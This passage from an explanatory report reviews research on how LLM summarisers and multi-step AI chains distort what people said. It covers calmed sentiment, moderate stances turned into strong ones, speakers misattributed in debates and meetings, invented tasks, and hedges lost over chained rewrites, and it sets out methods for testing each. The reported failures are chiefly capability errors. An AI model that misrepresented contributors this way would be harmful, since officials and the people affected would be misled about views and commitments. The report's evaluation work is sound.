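The December 2025 version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* by Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), added more models and found that an average of 26.4% of summaries changed the sentiment of the original. In a reader test described in UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading a review. The researchers had chosen examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the July version, at most 2.2% of review summaries changed the sentiment from negative to positive, so an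 ordinary summary would probably have a much smaller effect.

*When AI Rewrites the News* (2026) describes an experiment in which 225 Americans read news articles that a language model had rewritten with neutral or extreme sentiment and balanced or one-sided framing. The University of Delaware Sensify Lab (2026), which ran the experiment, found that framing had little effect on readers' perceptions, while extreme sentiment made articles seem more biased. The weak effect of framing isn't entirely reassuring, because readers who don't notice a one-sided frame have no reason to check the original.

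### Newer models tend to calm the news

Newer models have replaced most of those in *Frame In, Frame Out* and the July 2025 study. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested products that people were using in February and March 2026. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 US news articles from the built-in tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They labelled the articles and summaries with the same classifiers, so comparing the labels measures how far the summaries drifted from the articles.

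| Attribute | Share of articles with it that got a milder summary | Share of articles without it whose summary added it |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The two columns show percentages of different totals, so comparing them can mislead when one kind of article is rarer. For political slant, the published figures allow a comparison of counts. An average browser reduced the slant of about 1,650 of the 5,396 slanted articles and added slant to about 440 of the 8,381 neutral ones. Random labelling errors are unlikely to produce such a large difference. The finding for fear is less certain, because GPT-5.2, which did the labelling for fear, matched human labels only 74% of the time in a check on 25 articles and their summaries.

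The summaries calmed some positions more than others. They moderated 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues suggest that these differences may arise because articles express the stances in different ways. A consultation could have the same problem if one side mostly wrote emotional appeals and the other wrote measured criticism, because a summary that calmed everything would weaken the first side more.

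Xia and colleagues think calmer news may have benefits, such as less polarisation. But in a consultation, a person may want the official to know they are angry. In the Canadian audit, a quarter of the education concepts that a model checked were likewise softer in the official summary.

Other evidence for a pull towards the centre is weaker. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, to summarise 1,000 news articles. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary as left, centre or right. When the models had to be faithful, even the best, Grok 4, produced summaries whose labels matched the articles' existing ones only 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models drift towards centrist framing. But Gemini 3 Pro also tended to label original articles as centrist,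 and its labels for a separate set of articles agreed with the existing ones at a kappa of only about 0.2, so its labelling could explain the mismatch. Huang and colleagues used a different classifier and found very little centrist content in news summaries, so the results seem to depend heavily on the classifier.

Training on human preferences, in which a model learns to write answers that people rate highly, may be one cause of calmer summaries. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) used this training to teach two older models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to summarise. The sentiment of the summaries varied 30% to 40% less than before the training, and three human raters also found them more neutral.

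Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the emotional flattening in summaries mainly to a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. They report that a stronger penalty made the summaries flatter. This is odd, because the earlier version was more emotional, so a stronger penalty should have pulled the model back towards it. The flattening may be real, but this explanation needs another test.

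### Moderate opinions become strong ones

A person's opinion can be firm, mild or conditional, so news articles are a poor substitute for one. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested whether models preserve these differences. They gave a model one of 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for that stance. In a separate call, the same model then read the argument and chose which stance it expressed.

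The stance preservation rate is the average probability that the second stance matches the first:

$$SPR = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} T_{ii}$$

Here $T_{ii}$ is the probability of getting stance $i$ back after starting with it, and Liu and colleagues average the result over all the propositions. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7 with the standard prompts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.593:

| Starting stance | Preserved by GPT-5.4 |
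|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

GPT-5.4 nearly always preserved strong views but usually turned moderate ones into strong ones. Based on the published figures, it would have scored about 92% if the test had used only three categories (for, neutral and against), so a tool that sorts comments this way would miss most of the drift. Asking the model to check its work as an impartial reviewer and to reason at greater length raised the score to 0.775, but the model then preserved neutral stances less often than with the reviewer prompt alone.

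Nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned" to help find where the drift arose. Asked to disagree moderately, the model wrote arguments that most of them read as moderate but that it later read as strong. Asked to agree moderately, it wrote 20 arguments that all opposed the proposition. So the model made errors in both writing and reading, at least on this topic.

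The test starts with a stance label instead of a person's own words. A real comment contains reasons and conditions that could help a model judge how strongly someone feels, so the drift may be smaller in a consultation. But if a summary removes the anger from a comment about the library and also drops "I could live with shorter hours", the resident will sound calmer but more firmly opposed. A tester should therefore label tone and strength of opinion separately.

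Testimony can also lose its moral or personal frame. Spangher and colleagues warn that a summariser that always settles on the procedural reading would give an agency what a typical lawyer would have said, which the agency already knew. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) tested a possible remedy: keeping the source's morally charged words in the summary. This preserved more of the moral framing in news without making the summaries worse, but it risked adding moral framing to neutral passages. Quoting the contributor is a simple way to apply the same idea.

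### Labelling source and summary blind

A team can test its own AI intermediary without a special classifier. The team could take 100 comments and the intermediary's summary of each, remove the names and formatting, and shuffle the 200 texts. Two people then label every text independently, without knowing which are summaries. They might record whether the text blames the council, how angry it sounds and how firmly it takes a side.

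Style and length may reveal which texts are AI summaries. The team can make them harder to identify by adding summaries of the same comments written by people under the same word limit. The human summaries also show how much framing normally changes when people summarise.

Suppose the labels for blame come out like this:

| | Summary blames the council | Summary does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
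| Comment blames the council | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Comment does not | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The totals give the two distributions: 40% of the comments blame the council, compared with 28% of the summaries. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference, using only the pairs whose label changed:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(18 - 6)^2}{18 + 6} = 6.0$$

If changes in both directions were equally likely, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The AI intermediary therefore probably removes blame. If 12 pairs had changed in each direction, both distributions would show 40%, even though 24 summaries had different labels from their comments. The team should look at individual pairs as well as totals, and label some comments twice to see how often a label changes when the text does not.

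A single summary of all 100 comments gives the team no pairs to compare, so the team compares the share of comments that blame the council with the share of summary sentences that do. In a six-sentence summary, one sentence changes that share by 17 percentage points, so the team should have the AI intermediary write the summary many times and compare the average with that of several human-written summaries.

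## Who said what in debates and meetings

A summary of a debate can report every opinion accurately, in the right tone and proportion, and still credit some to the wrong people. Most checks miss this because they compare the summary with the debate as a whole. If a summary swaps two speakers' positions, both positions still appear in the debate.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, use an invented debate about office spending to show the problem. John strongly supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks the proposal is a waste of money, and Ringo wants pastries instead. Cunningham and colleagues score four summaries of this debate with two common metrics. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share. BERTScore gives each word an embedding that depends on its context, then matches it with the most similar word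 in the other text.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole debate | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Over the whole debate, both metrics penalised the accurate paraphrase more than the swap. Someone choosing between those two summaries by score would pick the one that wrongly has Paul arguing for doughnuts. Cunningham and colleagues propose scoring each speaker separately, as shown in the last column.

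### Reconstructing each speaker

The method gives a language model only the summary and a speaker's name, and the model lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that person. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with what the person said. If the summary attributes John's opinion to Paul, Paul's reconstruction will contain John's opinion and match Paul's speech poorly.

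The comparison gives three numbers:

$$P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{u \in \hat{x}} \max_{v \in x} \cos(u,v) \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{v \in x} \max_{u \in \hat{x}} \cos(u,v) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $x$ is the set of word embeddings in the speech and $\hat{x}$ is the set in the reconstruction. Precision $P$ falls when the summary credits a speaker with things they didn't say, and recall $R$ falls when it leaves out things they did say. $F$ combines the two, and its average over all the speeches is the debate's score. Inclusion bias means that recall is systematically lower for some group of speakers, and hallucination bias means the same for precision.

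Suppose a member of parliament makes four points about fishing. She says the quotas are too low for small boats, opposes a ban on night fishing, complains about the cost of inspections and asks for a fund for safer nets. According to the summary, she "called the quotas too low for small boats and supported a ban on night fishing". For simplicity, this example compares whole points instead of words and uses invented similarity scores. The quota point scores 0.9 and the night-fishing point 0.7, while the two missing points score at most 0.2 against anything in the reconstruction.

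$$P = \frac{0.9 + 0.7}{2} = 0.80 \qquad R = \frac{0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2}{4} = 0.50 \qquad F = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.50}{1.30} = 0.62$$

The low recall correctly reflects the omissions, but a precision of 0.80 is too high for a summary that reversed her position on the ban. Embeddings distinguish opposite opinions poorly, even within a single speech. The doughnut swap was easier to catch because John and Paul used different words, but it still scored only 0.06 below the accurate paraphrase. A tester could keep the reconstruction step and replace BERTScore with an entailment model or an LLM judge.

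Speakers who never appear in the summary need a special rule, because their reconstruction is empty. Standard BERTScore software gives them zero for both precision and recall. Cunningham and colleagues set precision to 1 and recall to 0, since a summary can't misquote someone it never mentions. That is reasonable, but it raises the average precision of groups that summaries often leave out. To find out whether a model misrepresents a group, a tester should also calculate precision for only the members who appear.

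Three experts checked the reconstructions of 30 speakers and found 96% of them accurate. Scores based on reconstructions by four different models correlated at 0.74 or higher. These checks support the reconstruction step but don't test whether BERTScore's scores match human judgments.

### Speaking order in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, the last period for which official translations of the transcripts exist. The debates contain 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models wrote 2,000 English summaries, half from the official English translations and half from the original multilingual transcripts.

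To measure the effect of speaking order, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores:

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected score, and $x$ runs from 0 for the first speech to 1 for the last. For Claude Sonnet 4, the three coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. Halfway through the debate the right-hand side is therefore −1.55, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. The same calculation with the other published coefficients gives:

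| Model | One step: first | Middle | Last | By theme: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

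In the "one step" columns, the model read the whole debate and summarised it directly. Claude Sonnet 4's score for a middle speaker was less than half its score for the first. Phi-4 and Gemma favoured the end of the debate and left out many middle speakers entirely. GPT-5 was a partial exception, because its scores declined slightly over the debate without a particular dip in the middle.

Some of this may be justified, because parliamentary debates usually open with the people responsible for a proposal and the main party speakers, whose speeches may deserve more attention. But different models favoured different speakers in the same debates, so importance can't explain the whole pattern. Shuffling the speeches and summarising them again would separate the effect of importance from that of position.

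Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the order effect in any of them, but it made GPT-5 worse overall, lowering its fitted score for a middle speaker from 0.42 to 0.28.

Cunningham and colleagues had more success when they had the model fill in a form for each speech, with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. In the "by theme" columns, the model then summarized the issues, positions, arguments and proposals separately across all the speeches, and wrote the final text from those four summaries. This made the scores more even for every model, and the first speakers lost some of their advantage.

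Having the models write the final summary straight from the forms significantly weakened the order effect only with GPT-5. With Phi-4 the effect became much worse, with a fitted score of 0.55 for the last speaker and still only 0.08 for speakers in the middle. The study attributes the improvement to step-by-step summarising in general but, judging by its coefficients, most of it came from the thematic stage.

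### Language and party

The Claude models gave lower scores to speeches in languages other than English, and the thematic method mostly didn't help. The language effect was smaller than the effect of speaking order. In Phi-4 and Gemma it was undetectable for middle speakers, whose scores were already close to zero.

It is hard to tell how much of the language gap comes from the summaries. Cunningham and colleagues used a multilingual embedding model to compare each English reconstruction with the speech in its original language. Such models tend to be weaker in languages with less training data, so an Estonian speech could score lower than an English one even if the summaries were equally faithful. The gap also remained when the models worked from official English translations, which is consistent with a measurement problem. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the embeddings,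 but suggest that the official translations may also have lost information, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. Scoring those translations against the original speeches would show how much of the gap exists before a model summarises anything.

Both Claude models also represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Phi-4 did the same once the structured methods had brought enough middle speakers into the summaries to allow a comparison. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning that more of what left-of-centre members said reached the summary. The published formula for this comparison accounts for speaking order but not speech length. If left-of-centre members gave shorter speeches, a summary could cover more of each one without favouring their politics. Li and colleagues found that political bias varied with the kind of text, so this result may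 not hold in other parliaments.

### Ten errors in summaries of conversations

A summary of a conversation has to turn the speakers' "I" and "you" into names. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) lists errors related to this change of viewpoint and to the back-and-forth of dialogue. Trained annotators marked ten kinds of error in Llama 3.3 70B's summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The researchers then tested whether LLM judges could find the same errors. The percentages below are balanced accuracy for whole summaries, on which guessing scores 50%.

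| Error | What is wrong with the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | The turns are in the wrong order | 78% | 73% |
| Missed turn | A whole turn is missing | 83% | 60% |
| Speaker misattribution | One speaker gets another's words | 71% | 73% |
| Speaker identity bias | It assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar | No cases | No cases |
| Viewpoint distortion | Something a speaker said appears as fact | 78% | 57% |
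| Wrong linking | It joins the wrong details together | 69% | 54% |
| Changed meaning | A changed word or phrase alters the meaning | 55% | 52% |
| Extrinsic conversation | It reports something that nobody said | 63% | 65% |
| Extrinsic context | It adds an outside explanation | 73% | 73% |
| Missed conversation | Any detail at all is missing | Not tested | Not tested |

About 30% of the summaries missed at least one turn, usually from the middle of the conversation, and 21% presented a speaker's statement as fact. Some detail was missing from 73%, as it would be from almost any short summary. Dialogue-level hallucinations, such as wrong speakers or wrong turn order, appeared in 24% of the summaries.

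These conversations were an easy test of attribution because each had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". With eleven committee members, there are many more ways to name the wrong speaker. The judges' scores of about 72% are also low for automating the check, because a judge at that level misses many misattributions, raises many false alarms, or does some of both.

### Tasks and decisions in workplace meetings

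Naming the wrong person in a workplace recap can also leave someone with a task they never agreed to do. Early researchers mostly asked what people wanted from a recap. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action Items* (Asthana, Hilleli and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 Microsoft trial in which seven employees tried a system built on older models. They liked short highlights for a quick overview and longer minutes for following the discussion.

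More recent studies count errors. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested models that answer questions about a meeting, which amounts to writing a small recap on request. A search program looked through 20 transcripts for natural questions that might expose a weakness, and learned from each round which kinds caused trouble. An LLM judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and completeness, and an answer failed if either score was 3 or lower. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of each kind of failure gives these approximate figures:

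| Failures per 1,000 questions | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 52 | 101 | 153 |
| Wrong speaker | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Tentative idea reported as a decision | 4 | 18 | 19 |
| Invented or over-specified task | 8 | 8 | 15 |

GPT-5.2-chat named the wrong speaker far less often than the older models, but it invented tasks about as often as GPT-4.1. A typical invented task was a general discussion reported as a commitment with an owner or a due date. Ordinary questions would probably cause fewer failures, because the search targeted hard ones. On five of the transcripts, it found 2.5 times as many failures as random probing.

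The judge in this study caught 93 of 95 speaker swaps planted in good answers. Differences between the tests may explain why this looks much better than the results in *DIAL-SUMMER*. Here, GPT-5.2 both planted the swaps and judged them, each altered answer contained one clear error, and the detection rate doesn't count false alarms. Swaps that arise naturally are probably harder to spot.

Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, simulated meetings so that they would know for certain who agreed to do what. They had a model invent 160 organisations, each with a hidden record of its people, projects and tasks, and turned the meeting scripts into 570 hours of artificial speech. Human raters correctly distinguished excerpts of the transcripts from real ones only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which sells a meeting notetaker, but they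 tested models from OpenAI and Google.

From audio alone, the OpenAI system assigned 49% of tasks to the right person and the Google system 7%, even though the Google system made fewer transcription errors (10% of words, compared with 16%). A speaker's name may never come up in the audio. When the systems also received voice samples, slides and emails, the OpenAI system assigned 69% of tasks correctly and the Google system 63%. With this extra information, a general LLM judge's faithfulness rating for the OpenAI system rose only from 3.1 to 3.4.

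### Errors that enter before the summary

Many attribution errors begin in the transcript. Software has to recognise the words and work out who spoke when, a task known as diarisation. It typically cuts the recording into stretches of speech, computes an embedding of the voice in each, and groups similar voices into "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on. If it miscounts the speakers, it can merge two people or split one person in two. In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) found that tuning how a system counts speakers for long dinner parties often made it worse on short office meetings, and vice versa.

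A common measure that covers both tasks is the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER. It joins up everything each speaker said, matches the software's speaker labels to the real people in the way that gives the fewest errors, and calculates

$$\text{cpWER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and $N$ is the number of words people actually said. Suppose a florist and a taxi driver say ten words each, and the software transcribes all 20 correctly but attributes three of the florist's words to the driver. The florist's transcript is missing three words and the driver's has three extra, so cpWER is 6/20, or 30%. The ordinary word error rate, which ignores speakers, would be zero.

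*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested five commercial services on 129 office meetings, each recorded by a single device in the room. The services' cpWER ranged from 34% to 55%. People talked over each other in about 30% of the speech, and most of the services assign each word to only one speaker. The services had even more trouble tracking people from one meeting to the next. The recordings contained 12 people, but the services, combined with voice-matching software, produced between 14 and 75 identities. With errors like these, a record of one councillor's promises over a year could be split among several "speakers". Vispute and colleagues are developing a competing system, so the overall error levels are more useful than their ranking of the services.

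Such errors had little effect on summary scores in a study by Cornell and colleagues. The researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise the same kind of office meeting from transcripts by different systems, with instructions to keep track of who said what. The transcripts' error rates ranged from about 11% to 70% on a version of cpWER that also checks timing. Yet the summaries received similar scores from older metrics and from GPT-4o, which judged them against the correct transcript. The scores didn't drop appreciably even when the researchers assigned every utterance to a random speaker, though they did drop when the researchers deleted half the words.

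Cornell and colleagues see this mainly as evidence that language models recover well from transcription errors. That is plausible for missing and misheard words, because context often makes the meaning clear, but much less plausible for random speaker labels. A model may work out a few names from remarks like "as Maria said", but it can't recover who made most of the points. The steady scores more likely mean that the judge and the metrics were not very sensitive to attribution, as with ROUGE-2 and BERTScore in the doughnut example.

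Other studies found harm that similarity metrics missed. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), which covers English conversations in healthcare and other settings, an LLM judge rated summaries of machine transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average than summaries of human ones, but BERTScore showed no significant difference. *SAUCE* (2026) follows a Spanish telephone call in which a man called Carlos did not receive help. After machine translation, the summary reported that he had not received attention. When speech recognition had also introduced errors, it reported that Carlos himself had shown a lack of interest, a mistake that could make a complaint look like an admission in an official interview.

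People in a meeting can often spot a wrong speaker label at once. The system in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) writes one short sentence about each speaker during the meeting, so that people can correct the labels before the errors spread. After the meeting, anyone who doubts a name has to check the recording or transcript, which is impossible if the recap tool kept neither.

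## Messages that pass through several AI steps

Large consultations usually produce more than one summary. If ten thousand comments are too long for a model to process at once, software splits them into batches, the model summarises each batch, and another step merges the summaries. Staff may then ask for a translation, a one-page version for a senior official and a paragraph for the minister. That paragraph can be five steps away from what contributors wrote, and each later step usually uses only the previous step's output.

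Suppose each step has a 95% chance of keeping a qualifier such as "only if bikes can use the lane". If the steps are independent, the chance that the qualifier remains after $n$ steps is $0.95^n$, which is 77% for five steps and 60% for ten. To keep 90% of qualifiers over five steps, each step would have to keep 97.9% of them.

Real chains don't follow this curve, partly because some points are much easier to lose than others. If five qualifiers in a hundred vanish at the first step and the other 95 are too prominent to drop, 95% will remain after one step and after ten.

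Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) saw this pattern in *Lost Before Translation*, where they passed an invented 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each step received only the previous message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. About nine details were left after 20 steps, as expected with a survival rate of 0.95 per step. After 100 steps, the chains still had 8.8 details on average, although the same rate would have left almost none. The name of the city survived in every run, while the hedges had a half-life of one step.

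### Drift towards a model's preferred text

Models also tend to push texts toward a similar level of assertiveness. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 steps all ten had settled near 4.4.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had already proposed a way to measure this pull. They started chains of 50 steps from 20 texts written by people, using six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran each combination five times and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step. They then fitted a line that predicts the final value from the starting value:

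$$y_{50} = a + b\,y_0$$

If further runs of the chain follow the same line and $b$ is between −1 and 1, the value settles at $a/(1-b)$, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. Its strength is $1-b$. Suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with $a = 6$ and $b = 0.5$. After one run of the chain, a text that starts at 8 ends at 10, and one that starts at 16 ends at 14. Further runs move both closer to the attractor, 12.

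Every combination had an attractor by this definition, which is easy to meet because any chain that doesn't widen the differences between texts qualifies. The strengths of the attractors are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost zero. Looser instructions also produced stronger attractors, and "rephrase" preserved positivity fairly well. On average, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o-mini made them longer.

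With the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral 7B's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Someone who tests only one step can therefore pick the wrong model.

The last step, when the AI writes for a human reader, can change a message more than all the earlier steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote posts about a job change, each expressing a different emotion. After 100 steps, an LLM judge still recognised anger in 94% of the chains that started with an angry post and anxiety in 96% of those that started with an anxious one. The researchers then asked the model to share the message with a human reader. Anger fell to 59% and anxiety to 27%, mostly because the judge now classified the texts as hopeful. A team that tests only the internal steps would miss this change. It adds to the calming that a single summary can cause.

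Disagreement also faded from the texts. A balanced text about data privacy began with three perspectives, but after 100 steps the texts contained an average of only 0.91. Ghafouri and Ferrara detected the perspectives by keywords, so they may have counted some reworded ones as lost. But an LLM judge also found that the texts had moved from describing people's views to setting out an analytical framework, which makes it harder to see that anyone disagrees.

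Each reader test had about 200 participants. Those who read the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while those who read the final version answered 42% correctly. Only 1% of the final version's readers could identify the councillor who had opposed the project. Yet in the sweetener test, readers found the final versions more credible than the originals.

Repeated paraphrasing changes certainty at different rates depending on the source text. Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase sentences from radiology reports and then paraphrase its own output. The model had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one step and 40% after five. If each step had independently raised the certainty of a fifth of the remaining sentences, the figure would have reached 67%. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first step. The radiology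 sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, which may have left more for later steps to remove.

### Repeated translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 texts each from collections of news, book summaries and film scripts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether the original supported the claims in each new English version, so the check would miss claims that were simply left out.

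In one chain through Thai, the original news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a £50,000 car. By round 10, the item described a bus that was fined $50,000, and by round 100, a small car that received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 stayed, but it was attached to the wrong party and changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment.

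On the news texts, support fell 4.5 times as steeply when Llama 3.1 8B translated through Thai as when it translated through French. In chains that combined several languages and models, support fell to 6.3% after ten rounds with French and Thai in each round, and to 5.4% when Chinese and German were added. Mohamed and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex chains distort faster. But the longer chain required 50 translations in ten rounds instead of 30, so the number of translations could explain the difference.

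They also tested two remedies on 30 news articles. With the temperature close to zero, support slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness will keep returning a text unchanged once it has done so. Any errors from the first rounds then stay in the text. Belem and colleagues found that zero temperature made certainty distortion worse in single rewrites, so this setting may limit the build-up of errors without protecting hedges.

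The other remedy was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. This preserved more of the original than only asking it to translate.

### Instructions to copy and instructions to condense

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human groups, repeated a 15-step telephone game but removed the original prompt's instruction to each model to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". The messages' cosine similarity to the original message then fell faster. The difference was small (0.011 in the regression) but very unlikely to be due to chance.

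The audit also found no significant difference between giving the models no instruction about accuracy and asking them to be as inaccurate as possible. The estimated difference was larger (0.044) but less precise, so this result doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

A strong model with a strict instruction can do far better than these results suggest. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) generated 100 briefs of 12 facts each, such as who was responsible for a task, and had a strong model reissue the complete brief six times. A separate call to the same model then answered 12 questions from each message without seeing the original brief. After six steps, at least 97.3% of the answers were correct in each of the five formats tested, which ranged from free prose to structured data. Every answer was correct when the model wrote in prose and was told to convey every fact and copy names,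 numbers and codes exactly. Asking the model to also analyse the brief at each step made almost no difference.

A model with only 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82% of the facts. When the model used a fixed data format, with set fields for details such as people and quantities, it lost 20% of the facts when it first converted the brief, but only 4.7 percentage points more over the next five steps. With free prose, it lost 21.8 points over those five steps.

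Zeng's results probably differ so much from Ghafouri and Ferrara's because Zeng asked for everything, while Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for the important parts. Zeng's kind of prompt suits translation or reformatting, but not a one-page brief for a minister, which has to leave things out. Zeng's briefs also contained plain facts without opinions or hedges, so the results don't show that a strong model would preserve a reluctant, conditional yes.

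*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluated LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), a system designed to carry people's own messages. LAAC interviews the sender, extracts the information and then answers the recipient's questions. It lost or distorted information at each hand-over, and it presented explicit statements, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

### Chains and trees

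All of these experiments used a chain, in which each step receives only the previous step's output. In a tree, the model summarises separate batches of the original comments and then merges the summaries, often over several levels.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) compares two ways to reduce $N$ passages to $M$. Merging one pair at a time can rewrite an early passage up to $N-M$ times, while merging all the pairs in each round, as in a tree, limits this to about $\log_2(N/M)$. If 64 batch summaries are reduced to one final text, the first summary could go through up to 63 rewrites with the first method and six with the second. If a qualifier in that summary has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has a 4% chance of surviving 63 rewrites and a 74% chance of surviving six. When the system adds batches to a running summary in order, the last batch is merged only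 once, so qualifiers in later comments are more likely to survive.

Chains are therefore worse for qualifiers, tone and the names attached to opinions, which can change with every rewrite. Trees have more trouble preserving how many people hold each view. Suppose ten of 100 commenters want a bus shelter, and the system splits the comments into ten batches of ten. If each batch contains one of these people and the model reports only points that at least two people make, the request is lost before any merging starts. With random batches, about four of the ten would still be alone in their batch on average. Merging also distorts counts. "Most commenters" may mean 15 people in one summary and 1,500 in another, so each point needs its number attached.

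A tree can also spread invented content, because a merging step that receives only summaries cannot check them against the source. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested a remedy on court records and novels of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They split each document into 8,000-token chunks and used Llama 3.1 models to summarise the chunks and merge the summaries. In the best version, each merging step also received key sentences from the source.

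Ou and Lapata then manually checked the claims in summaries of one novel. With ordinary merging, 59.1% were correct, compared with 72.7% when the model was also given source sentences. When source sentences replaced the summaries being merged, only 48.8% were correct, apparently because the model handled disconnected extracts poorly. One novel is little evidence, but automatic comparisons with expert summaries also favoured using summaries and source sentences together. The thematic method that evened out summaries of European Parliament debates was also a kind of tree, though it didn't go back to the speeches when merging.

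### Finding the step where a view was lost

To find out where a view disappeared, a tester has to keep every intermediate text. The tester lists the points in the original comments, then checks each text for every point and for anything new. For the bus lane, an invented record might look like this:

| Point | Batch summary | Merged summary | Translation | Minister's brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
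| The cyclist's support depends on bike access | Kept | Condition lost | Condition lost | Condition lost |
| The wheelchair user needs the bay to collect medicine | Kept | Kept | "Needs" became "prefers" | "Prefers" |
| The taxi driver wants potholes fixed first | Kept | Kept | Kept | Missing |
| Supporters expect cleaner air | Absent | Added | Added | Added |

The team should fix the merging prompt first, since the merging step caused two of the four faults. If the team had seen only the comments and the minister's brief, it could not have told which steps caused the faults.

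Testers need to compare each text with the original comments, because comparing it only with the previous text misses inherited errors. The minister's brief copied "prefers" correctly from the translation, so comparing those two texts would not reveal the error. To see how long errors last, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step and had the small model continue from both versions. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the text could have revealed the right name, so correcting it would have required going back to the original.

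For a long list of points, the tester can calculate how much each step keeps:

$$r_t = \frac{k_t}{k_{t-1}}$$

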